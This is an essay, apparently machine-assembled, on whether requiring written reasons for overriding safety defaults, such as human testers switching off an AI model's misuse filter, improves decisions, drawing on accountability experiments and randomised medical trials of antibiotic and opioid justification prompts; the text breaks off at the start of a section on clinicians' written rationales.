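# Written justification requirements for loosening AI safeguards

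## What a written justification requirement is and how it might work

A tester at an AI company wants to run a model with its misuse filter off to see how it responds to dangerous requests. The company allows this only if the tester first writes down why.

That rule is a written justification requirement, under which an override takes effect, or is permitted, only with a recorded reason. An override is a decision to depart from a safety default, either once or for a period. A safety default is a protective setting or rule that applies unless someone changes it. In the example, the default is a safeguard, which is a protection around an AI model. Misuse filters are often classifiers, separate models that label requests, outputs or actions as allowed or not. Other safeguards include training a model to refuse, monitoring its use, and running it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment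 that limits what a program or AI agent can access. Medicine, policing, the courts and spaceflight also have safety defaults, and people in those fields were writing down reasons for overrides well before AI companies were.

Many overrides are sound. OpenAI acknowledges that its cybersecurity safeguards may occasionally flag legitimate research or defensive work, and government testers such as the UK AI Security Institute need some safeguards off to do their job. The rule targets only careless overrides, meaning those that the person would not have made, or a competent reviewer would not have allowed, after considering the reasons. An override that stays in force until someone ends it is a standing exception, which carries an extra risk because it can remain after the reason for it no longer applies.

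### The forms, from weakest to strongest

1. An optional comment. GitHub, a site where programmers store code, blocks uploads that contain passwords or keys. A reviewer who lets one through may explain the decision or leave the comment blank. Strictly speaking this is not a requirement at all.
2. A menu of reasons. A programmer who can bypass that block alone picks from three: the secret is only for tests, the alarm is false, or a fix will come later.
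3. Free text. The box accepts a careful paragraph, and it accepts "testing".
4. Text that a named reviewer reads, possibly weeks after the override took effect.
5. Text that needs approval before anything changes. Under GitHub's *Bypass requests for push protection*, programmers without bypass rights submit a request and wait. Microsoft lets every customer adjust how strict the filters on its AI models are, but turning them partly or fully off takes approval. Microsoft (2026) told a customer on its support forum that the form asks for a justification and that a "gating team" decides by use case.
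6. Published text, which outsiders can read and criticise.

The US government requires a written justification for waiving certain safeguards on its own AI systems. In a 2025 memorandum, OMB, the White House budget office, set minimum practices, such as testing before deployment, for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. An agency's chief AI officer may waive a practice for a particular system only after determining in writing that following it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must base this determination on a risk assessment specific to that system and its context. The officer cannot delegate the decision, must recertify the waiver every year and must send OMB the scope, justification and evidence within 30 days. The agency then publishes a summary.

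Even so, the waiver takes effect without a response from OMB, and the same official writes the reason and grants the waiver. A rule can therefore be strong on publicity and weak on approval, so the list is only a rough ranking. Rules also differ in how much an official may waive. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that the Department of Homeland Security now lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement in its AI directive, including its bans on certain uses.

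A reason, an approval and a confirmation click are separate things, and any of them can exist without the others. A manager can approve an override that nobody has explained, and a click doesn't show why someone confirmed. Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for vetted security workers, has all three. Applicants describe their professional use case on OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* form, the company approves or declines, and OpenAI tells users that approval changes nothing until Daybreak is on for the request itself. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) draws a similar distinction for machines that refuse orders. The user can override a refusal based on safety or efficiency by showing authority and accepting liability, but has to argue against a refusal based on norms, and only the argument involves a reason in the sense used here.

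### How the rule could help

The simplest way a written justification requirement might work is through friction. Writing a justification takes time and effort, whatever its content, so people skip overrides that are not worth the trouble. The Becker Friedman Institute, an economics centre at the University of Chicago, illustrates this with a doctor who faces an insurer's paperwork and thinks that nobody would go through the hassle unless the drug were truly necessary.

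The effort of justifying a request deters people from making it. In *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy*, Brot, Burn and colleagues (2024) studied prior authorization, under which a doctor must justify a drug before the insurer pays for it. Using the random assignment of some Medicare patients to drug plans, they found that the restriction cut use of a drug by 26.9%. Insurers also deny some requests, so the effort of applying doesn't explain the whole reduction. Half of the patients affected got a related drug and half got none.

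Whether friction deters the right people is much less certain. In a field experiment on aid applications in Indonesia, Alatas, Purnamasari and colleagues (2013) moved the application site further away, and rich and poor households dropped out in roughly equal proportions. Naik (2025), in *Mental Health and the Targeting of Social Assistance*, found in Dutch data that higher barriers disproportionately screened out people with poor mental health, who on Naik's estimates needed the benefits more. A long form for loosening a misuse filter could likewise deter overworked testers with good reasons more than idle ones with bad reasons.

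Writing a justification might also make the person think. To complete the sentence "the filter has to be off because", the tester must recall what the filter is for and consider whether a milder change, such as a looser threshold, would be enough. This can work even if nobody reads the text, but only if the tester writes it before the decision is final.

A written justification requirement can also work through accountability, the expectation of having to explain a decision to someone who can reward or punish. People who expect to be punished for a bad reason may never submit one. In the Indonesian study, for example, applicants faced an asset test, and Alatas and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in targeting to richer households who expected to fail it and so did not apply. The effort of applying was small, but together with the test it was enough to deter them.

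Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason‐Giving*, expect both writing and accountability to make judging more careful. Stack, in *Putting Agency Reason-Giving to the Test*, reads experiments by the legal scholar Edward Stiglitz as showing that giving reasons disciplines people most when they expect review. Stack also discusses a point from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, that giving a reason commits the giver, at least provisionally, to acting the same way wherever that reason applies. For example, if a tester justifies switching off a filter by writing "the filter slows us down", a reviewer can point out that the same reason would justify switching it off in every test.

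These routes lead to different predictions, which helps in telling them apart. If the requirement works through friction, any equally tedious step would work as well, even one unrelated to the safeguard. If it works by making people think, a private note should help. If it works through accountability, one line is enough provided someone reads it, and a long text in an unread log should achieve little beyond adding friction.

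### How it could fail, and what it costs

Boilerplate is a stock reason that would fit almost any override, so it doesn't explain why a particular one is needed. For example, "required for testing" is true of every request a tester makes. Once people learn which phrase is accepted, they can enter it in a few seconds without thinking, and a reviewer has nothing to object to.

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) suggests that a reviewer might accept an empty justification. It reports an experiment at a university copying machine, in which an experimenter asked to go ahead of people who were about to copy and gave no reason, an empty one ("because I have to make copies") or a real one (being in a rush). When the favour was small, 60% agreed when given no reason, 93% when given the empty one and 94% when given the real one. When it was large,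 the figures were 24%, 24% and 42%. The groups had only 15 to 25 people each, the gap for large favours fell short of conventional significance, and a stranger doing a favour does not have a reviewer's duty. Still, the pattern is worrying for routine overrides, because a reviewer with a queue of requests that all look minor is in much the same position as someone asked for a small favour.

Rationalisation is harder to catch. The person decides first and then sincerely composes reasons, so the text may be detailed, specific and accurate without having influenced the decision. Stiglitz (2021), in *Empty Reasons?*, traces the suspicion to the legal realists of about a century ago, who thought that judges decide first and find reasons afterwards. On the stronger versions of that view, reasons are so pliable and self-deception so easy that a duty to explain barely constrains anyone. *Governed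 Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) proposes that an explanation should record the reasoning as it occurred, which would exclude any summary composed afterwards. This standard is hard to enforce for human beings, because an organisation can insist that the text come before the override but cannot tell whether the tester had already decided before writing it.

Even a rule that works can delay sound overrides or lead people to abandon them. Anthropic aims to answer applications to its Cyber Verification Program, another scheme for security workers, within two business days, which is quick for a planned project but slow for someone in the middle of an attack. In an American Medical Association survey cited by Penn LDI, a health policy institute, 80% of physicians said that prior authorization can sometimes lead to abandoned treatment. The association ran the survey as part of a campaign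 against prior authorization, so the figure should be discounted somewhat. Friction can do more harm than good even when it screens out the right people. Unrath studied what happened when recipients of SNAP, the US food assistance programme, no longer had to file a quarterly report. The change mostly kept less needy households enrolled, but Unrath concluded that it still improved welfare.

### An invented example

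Suppose an AI company gets 200 override requests a month, 150 of them sound and 50 careless, and then starts requiring written justifications. The numbers here are made up.

| What the rule does | Sound overrides | Careless overrides | Total | Careless share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 150 | 50 | 200 | 25% |
| Friction deters 20% of each kind | 120 | 40 | 160 | 25% |
| The rule deters 10% of sound and 60% of careless | 135 | 20 | 155 | about 13% |
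| Boilerplate suffices | 150 | 50 | 200 | 25% |

A manager who tracks only the total number of overrides sees 160 under plain friction and 155 under the selective rule, and would reasonably call both a success. But plain friction prevented 30 sound overrides along with 10 careless ones, so it is beneficial only if a careless override does more than three times as much harm as a sound one does good. The selective rule prevented 15 sound overrides and 30 careless ones, so it is beneficial if the harm is more than half the benefit.

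### Why a fall in overrides is not enough

Real data can be ambiguous in the same way. In US federal contracting, competitive bidding is the default and a no-bid award is the override. From March 2011, officials had to justify in writing any no-bid award of more than $20 million under a programme for disadvantaged small businesses. Smaller awards needed no justification, and the legal test for when a no-bid award was allowed stayed the same.

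*Empty Reasons?* (Stiglitz, 2025), the published version of the 2021 draft, found that the requirement substantially raised the chance of competition. The draft estimated the increase at roughly 25 to 35 percentage points relative to smaller contracts. This is probably the best field evidence that such rules change behaviour, but it does not isolate the effect of the writing, because an official also had to approve the justifications, which were then published. The number of large awards also dropped, by more than half relative to small ones on the draft's estimate, and Stiglitz could not determine whether the lost awards were favouritism or good contracts. The published version adds that sophisticated parties sorted themselves around the $20 million threshold.

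Other changes coincided with the rule. GAO's *DOD Small Business Contracting* (2016) confirms that large no-bid awards at the Defense Department fell steadily after the rule, but the officials auditors interviewed overwhelmingly credited a department-wide push for competition, and almost half of the offices also mentioned shrinking budgets or needs. Government Executive (2013) reported that six of eight recent contracts in an audit did not comply with the rule because contracting officers were unaware of it or confused by it.

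The number of waivers can also fall because agencies reclassify their AI uses, since a use that no longer counts as high-impact needs no waiver. When the deadline for OMB's minimum AI practices arrived in April 2026, FedScoop found that some agencies had reclassified uses. The new classifications may well be correct, but the number of waivers doesn't show whether they are.

So a fall in overrides does not show better overrides. Three other measures would come closer.

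The most direct measure is what happened after overrides went ahead and after people gave up on them. In one small example from GAO, the Army replaced a ten-year, $397 million no-bid contract for running a base with a competitively bid four-year contract for $140 million. If the work stayed the same, the annual cost fell from about $40 million to $35 million. This measure is weaker for AI safeguards because most careless overrides will do no visible harm, and sound overrides that people abandon leave no record.

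Another measure is the share of overrides that a reviewer would reject without knowing whether the person had to write a reason. In the invented example, that share would fall from 25% to 13% under the selective rule and stay at 25% under plain friction. The reviewer should judge from the facts of the case without seeing the justification, because otherwise people who are good at rationalising will have too many of their overrides approved.

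The easiest test of written justifications is whether they differ between cases. An organisation can remove the names and dates, shuffle the justifications, and ask someone to match each to its override. If they cannot, the texts are boilerplate. A successful match proves less, since a rationalisation can also be specific. Reviewers need testing as well. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes planting an error in the safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe, and asking the decision-maker to find it. An organisation could similarly add a few worthless justifications to the approval queue and count how many are approved.

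## Laboratory experiments on people who must explain their decisions

Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether people make better decisions when they expect to explain them. In a typical experiment, all participants get the same evidence, but some learn that they will have to justify their judgment to another person, while the rest stay anonymous. Participants usually expect an interview, so most of this work concerns accountability more than writing. It is still useful for designing an override form, because experimenters can vary who asks for the explanation and when, which organisations rarely do.

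### When accountability makes people think harder

In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed this literature to find out when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. They concluded that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thought only under fairly narrow conditions. People must learn that they will have to explain their decision before they commit to it, and they must not know the audience's views. They must also believe that the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy and has a legitimate reason to ask for an explanation. It also helps if the audience is interested in how they reached the decision and not just in how it turned out.

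Tetlock told Beck (2017), in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. Whether accountability helps depends on the conditions, because people can often respond to it in easier ways than by thinking. If they know what the audience wants to hear, they can say it, and if they have already committed themselves to a decision, they can defend it. They have to imagine what a reasonable critic might object to only when they can do neither.

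In an experiment Tetlock published in 1983, participants read the evidence in a murder case, with either the incriminating or the exonerating material first. Participants whose judgments were anonymous gave too much weight to whatever they read first, a bias called the primacy effect. Those who expected to justify their judgments did not, and they also remembered more of the evidence. According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of Tetlock's early work, this held only when people learned before reading the evidence that they would have to justify their judgments. Those who learned afterwards had presumably already interpreted the later evidence in light of the earlier evidence and could not read it afresh.

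A permanent rule about overrides meets this condition almost automatically, because a tester who has filled in the form once knows they will have to do it again next time. Telling testers only that the decision is important would probably not have the same effect. In a 1987 experiment by Tetlock and Kim, accountability made people less overconfident when they predicted other people's personalities, whereas raising the importance of such a task has increased overconfidence.

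### What people do once they have committed themselves

The most informative experiment for override forms is by Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*. They asked 325 people for their positions on affirmative action, university tuition, a nuclear freeze and capital punishment. Some participants were anonymous. The others expected to justify their positions in a taped conversation with another participant, whose views were liberal, conservative or unknown to them.

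Half of each group wrote down their private thoughts before marking their positions on a scale, and half did so afterwards. In both halves, everyone who expected a conversation knew about it before taking a position. Coders scored the thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. A score of 1 meant that the person saw only one side, 3 that they recognised competing considerations, and 5 that they also worked out how those considerations relate to each other.

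| Average complexity of thoughts | Anonymous | Partner's views unknown | Liberal partner | Conservative partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote before taking a position | 1.56 | 2.05 | 1.66 | 1.76 |
| Wrote after taking a position | 1.64 | 1.39 | 1.32 | 1.47 |

Among people who wrote before committing to a view, only those who did not know their partner's views thought in clearly more complex ways. Among people who wrote after committing, accountability made thinking simpler. This is defensive bolstering, in which people focus on reasons why they are right and their critics are wrong. The effect required both commitment and an audience, since anonymous participants scored about the same whether they wrote before or after committing.

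So a form that people complete after an override could be worse for their thinking than no form. This matters much more for a standing exception, which somebody has to reconsider later, than for a single override, where it hardly matters because the decision is over. Tetlock and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw in which decision-makers put the most additional resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board. A tester who has defended a switched-off filter to a hostile reviewer may likewise find it harder to admit three months later that the filter should be switched back on.

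These effects are smaller than the labels suggest. Even the highest-scoring group averaged about 2 on a scale that runs to 7, roughly halfway between seeing one side and acknowledging two. The question of capital punishment also has no correct answer, so the experiment measured how people thought, not whether they decided well. Every group wrote down its thoughts, so the experiment cannot show what effect writing had.

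### Judging the process or the outcome

An organisation can hold people accountable for how they made a decision (process accountability) or for how it turned out (outcome accountability). Override forms mostly create process accountability, but reviews after an incident often end up judging the outcome. Careless overrides of AI safeguards seldom do visible harm, so an organisation that judges testers by outcomes will mostly reward them for being lucky.

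In 1996, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared process accountability with outcome accountability in experiments where people had to judge how likely things were. In one experiment, process accountability improved calibration, meaning that events to which people assigned a 70% chance happened closer to 70% of the time. In the other, it improved only people's ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Overall accuracy did not improve, as Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) point out in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*. Process accountability also led people to use irrelevant information more often. The usual explanation for the gains is that people who answer for outcomes become anxious and rigid, while those who answer for their procedure feel safe as long as they can defend it.

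In three studies, de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment*, found that process accountability led to better judgments than outcome accountability when people could weigh each piece of information separately and add up the results. The advantage disappeared when the pieces interacted. Many override decisions involve such interactions. For example, switching off a misuse filter may be harmless inside a sandbox but reckless with internet access, so a tester who scores the filter and the network separately will get the wrong answer. Still, I would not be too pessimistic, because a person can reason explicitly about a combination of two conditions, which was much harder in the laboratory tasks.

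A more basic problem is that many studies had no group free of both kinds of accountability. When people accountable for their process did better than people accountable for their outcomes, those studies could not show whether process accountability helped or outcome accountability hurt. Hoffmann and colleagues did compare people who had to justify their process with people who had to justify nothing, to test whether having to justify a judgment makes people weigh the evidence by rule instead of recalling similar cases.

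Participants estimated how poisonous cartoon bugs were, on a scale from 0 to 50, from the length of their legs, antennae and wings and their number of spots. They practised on 25 bugs, ten times each, and were shown the right answer after each estimate. After 20 of these 250 estimates, chosen at random, one group had to write an explanation that would let another person reproduce the estimate. The closer that person came, the better the participant's chance of winning a €50 voucher. For 144 people in Berlin, the features interacted in determining the right answer. For 110 people in Basel, the right answer was a weighted sum of the four features, 4*a* + 3*b* + 2*c* + *d*, a kind of task where justification should help most.

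Writing justifications did not improve accuracy in either Berlin or Basel. On a final test without explanations, the average error in Berlin was 6.2 for people who had been writing justifications and 5.5 for those who had not. In Basel it was 6.2 against 5.8. The analysis favoured no effect over a benefit. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that process accountability may have looked good in earlier studies because outcome accountability made people worse. People became slightly less confident just after writing, so the task may have made them doubt themselves without making them more accurate.

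The explanations were a poor guide to who was good at the task. The correlation between how informative they were and how accurate their writers had become was −0.03 in Berlin and 0.16 in Basel. If override forms are similar, a reviewer who approves the well-written ones will favor good writers, who may not have better judgment.

Of these experiments, this one most resembles a justification box that somebody reads later, but it probably understates what such a box can do. Participants already had feedback and money to make them careful, and they wrote each explanation after giving their estimate, so it could improve only later estimates. Hoffmann and colleagues also cite experiments by Ashton, from 1990 and 1992, in which stating reasons improved accuracy even without social pressure. The evidence that writing alone makes people think is therefore mixed, and weaker than the evidence that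 having an audience does.

### From the laboratory to the workplace

Many of the participants were students, but Fandt, in *Encouraging Decision Vigilance Through Increased Accountability*, gave a realistic exercise to 140 customer service representatives, and *Do the Right Thing* (1999), discussed below, used advertising staff. The groups were small, with the 325 people in the 1989 experiment divided into eight groups of about 40. The participants' audience was usually a stranger with no power over them, whereas a tester's reviewer may also influence promotions.

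The experiments also combine several sources of accountability. *Reimagining accountability in K–12 education* (Gill, Lerner and Meosky, 2016) lists four: knowing that someone is watching, knowing that others can trace an act to you, expecting to give reasons, and expecting an evaluation. In the 1989 experiment, the accountable participants signed their names and expected a tape recorder as well as a conversation. A log that records who switched off a filter, with no box for reasons, might therefore achieve part of the same effect with almost no extra work. An organisation could find out what its justification box adds by comparing it with such a log.

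Accountability can also strengthen biases. Hall (2015) lists studies that link it to more age stereotyping, wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations. One reason is that people who expect to justify a choice look for the easiest one to defend. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, cite evidence that this makes them more prone to the decoy effect, in which adding a clearly inferior option makes a similar but better one look more attractive. A tester filling in a form could trigger this effect, even unintentionally, by listing "switch off every safeguard" as the rejected alternative to switching off one.

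Patil and colleagues raise the more damaging objection that the laboratory version of process accountability hardly exists in organisations. Experimenters deliberately don't tell participants what counts as a good procedure, so participants look for reasoning that almost anyone would accept. Employees usually know the approved procedure and can follow it, or write as if they had, so a duty to explain may produce conformity even where the procedure is bad. The wording also matters, because changing "we ask that you explain" to "you will be required to explain" turns a request into a demand, and people tend to resent a control system that they feel treats them as incompetent.

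The largest test in a workplace, *A Field Experiment Testing Whether Accountability Reduces Racial Gaps in Performance Evaluations* (2026), covered 3,266 managers at one company, who rated 17,149 employees. The researchers fixed their analysis in advance and found no evidence that accountability narrowed the rating gaps between white and minority employees. They think neither a small sample nor inattentive managers explain this. Similar wording did change decisions in an online experiment with hypothetical cases, as one would expect if laboratory results overstate effects at work.

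The field experiment is a good reason not to assume that adding a sentence about accountability to an existing form will have any effect. Its result may not apply directly to overrides, though, because it measured a racial gap averaged over many ratings, while an override is a single decision that a reviewer can examine. Some managers may also have thought harder without changing that average. The antibiotic trial in the next section had a better result.

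### What this predicts for an override form

Timing is the easiest thing to get right. Testers should complete the form before the override takes effect, and preferably before they tell colleagues that the filter is going off, since announcing the decision also commits them to it. If the 1989 results apply here, forms written before the decision should mention a risk or a milder alternative more often than forms written afterwards, which should mostly defend the decision. An organisation could check this by counting the forms in each group that mention one. The count would somewhat overstate the form's benefit, because participants in 1989 were writing private thoughts, while testers write for a reader and may add a token risk once they learn that reviewers like to see one.

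The person who reads the justifications should understand the work and have an obvious right to ask for them. Lerner and Tetlock warned that people who see an audience as illegitimate may assert their views more vigorously or stop engaging with the task. A reviewer who has never run a safety test could easily provoke either reaction. Some testers might write angry paragraphs, and the rest might write only "required for testing."

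The reader's preference is the hardest condition to control. A safety-team reviewer whom everyone expects to say no is also an audience with known views, so testers would be likely to drop sound requests along with careless ones. Published criteria have a similar drawback. People need to know the rules to apply, but the more precisely a company describes an acceptable reason, the easier it is to write one. A reasonable compromise is to list the facts the form must contain, such as the safeguard, the duration and the sandbox, but not to publish model answers.

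### When the manager wants the override

Suppose a manager has told the team that a test must finish by Friday and that the misuse filter is slowing it down. Before switching the filter off, a tester has to justify the decision to that manager in writing. Requiring the justification in advance is right, but the tester knows what the manager wants, and the manager cares more about meeting the deadline than about getting an accurate account of the risk.

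The experiments suggest that the tester will lean towards the manager's view. In the 1989 study, people who wrote their thoughts first and expected a liberal partner took positions about 0.7 points more liberal, on a 7-point scale, than anonymous participants did. Those who expected a conservative partner were about 0.4 points more conservative. Most participants were already liberal, which probably explains why the liberal shift was larger. A tester who also wants to go home on Friday is like a liberal participant with a liberal partner, and has little reason to resist the manager's view.

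More time to think would not necessarily help. People shifted significantly towards their partner's view only when they wrote down their thoughts before taking a position. Tetlock and colleagues infer that the shift came from real thinking, as people imagined their partner's perspective and absorbed some of it. The tester may therefore come to sincerely believe that the filter is unnecessary, and the form will then show no sign of pressure.

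Studies in settings closer to work had similar results. In *The social context of accountability*, a Virginia Tech study, 191 people rated performance, expecting a supervisor to review their ratings. Those who knew the supervisor's view shifted their ratings towards it and became less accurate. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability pushed them towards the kind of evidence their professional group preferred and made them more confident whether or not they were right.

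Sending the form to someone whose view the tester does not know should remove the pressure to give the manager's answer, but it may not make the tester think more carefully. In the Virginia Tech study, raters were predicted to be more accurate when they did not know the supervisor's view, but the study found no such gain. The manager also still decides the tester's next appraisal, so the tester will keep writing partly for the manager. In this case a company should expect little from the tester's reasons and rely instead on a reader who can refuse the override and does not report to the manager.

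## Doctors who must justify antibiotics and drug-warning overrides

The strongest randomised test of a written justification requirement took place in American primary care. Viruses cause the vast majority of acute respiratory infections in adults, such as colds, flu and bronchitis, and doctors often prescribe antibiotics for them even though antibiotics don't work against viruses. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment* (Persell, Friedberg and colleagues, 2013), which sets out the plan for the trial, reports that these infections account for 44% of all outpatient antibiotic prescriptions. An unnecessary prescription can cause side effects, and it helps bacteria become resistant. The safety default is therefore to prescribe no antibiotic, and prescribing one is the override.

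Training, feedback and financial incentives had generally cut prescribing by only about 10%, and ignorance did not seem to be the main problem. The researchers wanted an intervention that would work on doctors who know the guideline but are facing a patient who expects a prescription.

### What the doctor saw

When a doctor ordered an antibiotic for a condition such as acute bronchitis, a message appeared on the screen with a short summary of the guideline. The doctor could cancel the order, or go ahead by ticking a box and typing a reason in their own words. According to the message, the reason would go into the patient's record, where other clinicians could see it. If the doctor left the reason blank, the prescription still went through, but the sentence "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given" appeared in the record.

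That sentence is the cleverest part of the design because it made leaving the field blank embarrassing, whereas on most forms a blank is the easiest way to avoid embarrassment. A doctor could avoid it only by cancelling the order or writing something that a colleague might read. Nobody had to approve the prescription or was assigned to read the reasons, so accountability depended only on the possibility that someone would read them.

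The prompt also reminded doctors of the guideline and took a little of their time. Persell and colleagues expected all of this to help. Combining these effects is sensible if the aim is to reduce prescribing, but it means the trial could not show how much the writing contributed.

False alarms were probably rare, because the message did not appear for patients whose records listed conditions that make the guideline a poor fit, such as heart failure or chronic lung disease.

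### Eighteen months of prescribing

Meeker and colleagues published the results in JAMA in 2016. The trial covered 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles and lasted 18 months. Besides the prompt, it tested a list of alternative treatments that appeared when a doctor entered the diagnosis, and peer comparison, a regular email about the doctor's own prescribing. The 10% of doctors with the lowest rates of unnecessary prescribing learned that they were top performers. Everyone else read in the subject line that they were not, and that they prescribed too many unnecessary antibiotics.

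The researchers randomly divided whole practices among all the combinations of the three interventions, from none to all three. This factorial design let them use the same practices to test several interventions at once. All the clinicians, including the controls, also took a short course on the guidelines.

A prescription counted as inappropriate if the recorded diagnosis did not warrant antibiotics and the patient had no other condition that might. Writing a better justification did not change how a prescription was counted. Doctors could have improved the figures by recording a different diagnosis, but the researchers looked for this in a pilot study and found no sign of it.

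Inappropriate prescribing fell in every group. Doctors who had to write justifications or received peer comparisons reduced it significantly more than the control group did, but those who only saw alternatives did not. The table gives the rates at the end of the trial and a year after the researchers removed all three interventions. The figures come from *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, a news article by CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

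| Visits with an inappropriate antibiotic | When the interventions ended | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| Written justification | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% |

Practices that required written justification ended with antibiotic prescribing rates only about 8 percentage points below the controls. USC Schaeffer Center's *Without a ‘Nudge;’ Old Prescribing Habits Die Hard*, an announcement from the university that led the study, reports a reduction of 18 points compared with controls for written justification, and 16 for peer comparison. The 18 points are almost certainly the total fall in prescribing at the justification practices, from roughly one visit in four to one in sixteen, without subtracting the fall among the controls.

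Even the 8 points are only a rough guide, because they don't account for where each group started. The practices that only received suggested alternatives also finished well below the controls, although that intervention had no statistically significant effect.

The rate fell among the control doctors even though they never saw the prompt. They had taken the course and knew that researchers were counting their prescriptions, and unnecessary prescribing was already in long-term decline. A clinic that introduced the prompt without a control group would have credited it with the whole 18-point fall, though perhaps half of it would have happened anyway.

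The pilot was a more extreme case. Persell, Doctor and colleagues (2016), in *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, tested the same three interventions on 28 clinicians at a single Chicago clinic. Inappropriate prescribing fell from 24.7% of visits to 5.2% in a year. It fell from 22.2% to 4.7% among clinicians who had to justify prescribing antibiotics and from 29.4% to 5.9% among those who did not. The estimated effect of the justification prompt was almost exactly zero, although the study was too small to rule out a large effect in either direction. The researchers suspected that the clinicians changed because they knew someone was watching, or because they talked to each other.

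### After the prompts disappeared

Linder and colleagues followed the main trial's practices for a year after the interventions ended, over 7,489 visits. The justification practices' advantage over the controls shrank from about 8 points at the end of the trial to under 2 points a year later, and was no longer statistically significant. Peer comparison still had a significant effect.

The relapse counts against the idea that writing reasons teaches people to think. If it did, doctors who had spent 18 months working out why they wanted to prescribe should have carried some of that care into the following year. The relapse fits better with friction or accountability, both of which ended when the box was removed. It could also mean that doctors had needed the reminder.

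According to CIDRAP, the researchers thought the effects of peer comparison lasted longer partly because clinicians may have quickly noticed when the prompts stopped, but not when the emails did. They also suggested that careful prescribing might have become part of the doctors' professional self-image. If so, that change was probably fragile. *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses* (2024) looked at 29 practices that had used a training session and peer comparison. Doctors had prescribed antibiotics at 35.2% of visits before the programme and 23.0% during it. In the 14 months after the feedback ended, the rate rose to 28.9%, reversing about half of the improvement.

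Linder advised keeping the interventions permanently because they are cheap. Organisations that use override forms should likewise not expect to drop the forms once people have learned from them.

### Which part of the prompt matters

Later trials varied the design, but none cleanly isolated the effect of writing a reason. In *Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability* (2024), Persell, Petito and colleagues tested prompts meant to reduce three other habits at 60 Chicago-area practices: prostate cancer blood tests (PSA tests) in men aged 76 or over, urine tests without a specific reason in women aged 65 or over, and overly aggressive diabetes treatment in patients aged 75 or over. Doctors saw warnings about all three, but only the two kinds of test required a written reason. As in the antibiotic trial, the reason went into the record, or a note that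 the doctor had given none.

| Annual rate per 100 patients | Practices with prompts | Control practices | Adjusted effect | Written reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSA tests | 32.0 to 28.5 | 28.2 to 32.4 | −8.7 | Yes |
| Urine tests | 33.7 to 24.2 | 27.3 to 24.9 | −5.5 | Yes |
| Diabetes overtreatment | 20.0 to 16.7 | 15.9 to 15.9 | −1.4 | No |

The written reason may not explain the difference, because skipping a test is much easier than taking a patient off a drug, and the researchers did not randomly decide which warnings would have a box. They also describe a trial by Ho and colleagues in which similar alerts, without a request for reasons, had no significant effect. Those alerts also left out the warnings about harm, so the missing box may not explain that result. At a Los Angeles veterans' health system, a recommendation alone, with no box, reduced PSA testing, although that study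 was not randomised.

Here, by contrast, PSA testing rose among the controls, so most of the prompt's effect was to prevent an increase. A manager who looked only at the practices with prompts would have seen a modest fall and underestimated the prompts' effect.

The urine result is weaker than it looks, because a test counted as unjustified only if the record contained no relevant symptom or diagnosis. A doctor who began to record "urinary frequency" improved the figure without ordering fewer tests. The total number of urinalyses fell by only about 1 per 100 women. HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025) reports that the effect on urine tests lasted after the researchers removed the prompts, but the effect on PSA tests did not. One possible explanation is that doctors had learned to fill in the record properly, which is easier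 to keep doing than ordering fewer tests.

*Effect of Different Interventions to Help Primary Care Clinicians* (Kraemer, Althouse and colleagues, 2022) came closer to isolating the effect of requesting a justification. The trial covered 22,616 patients with acute pain, such as back pain or a headache, who had not recently taken opioids. Every doctor who ordered an opioid, even in the control group, saw a guideline, and some were also asked to type a reason that would be visible in the record. But the committees that oversaw the health systems' software asked the researchers not to insert a line when a doctor left the box empty, so leaving it blank was no longer embarrassing.

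Doctors prescribed opioids to 4.2% of patients in the control group, 3.6% in the justification group, 2.6% in the peer comparison group and 1.9% in the group with both. After adjustment, the effect of justification was not statistically significant, while peer comparison cut the odds of a prescription by 40%.

The missing line may have weakened the justification, but this trial is poor evidence either way. The researchers had planned for a prescribing rate of about 20%, but the actual rate was 3.1%, which left few prescriptions to prevent. Their estimate of justification's effect ranges from a 54% reduction in the odds of prescribing to an 18% increase. The peer comparison result is also odd, because the odds were already 40% lower before the emails began, several months into the trial. Either doctors were reacting to the prospect of being compared, or those practices prescribed fewer opioids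 to begin with.

Evidence from Kaiser Permanente, a large health system, suggests that being observed affects how doctors prescribe. The organisation introduced prompts to help its Southern California doctors comply with a state opioid law. *Opioid and Naloxone Prescribing Following Insertion of Prompts* found that prescribing also became safer for patients whom the prompts did not target. The inconvenience of a prompt cannot easily explain this, because no prompt appeared for those patients. The paper attributes the change partly to doctors knowing that the organisation was monitoring them.

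### What doctors wrote

*A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions* (2022) examined 560 reasons that 50 primary care clinicians typed into such boxes. The reasons came from three pilot studies in 2019, on opioids, on risky medicines for older people, and on PSA and urine tests. The last was the pilot for the 60-practice trial above.

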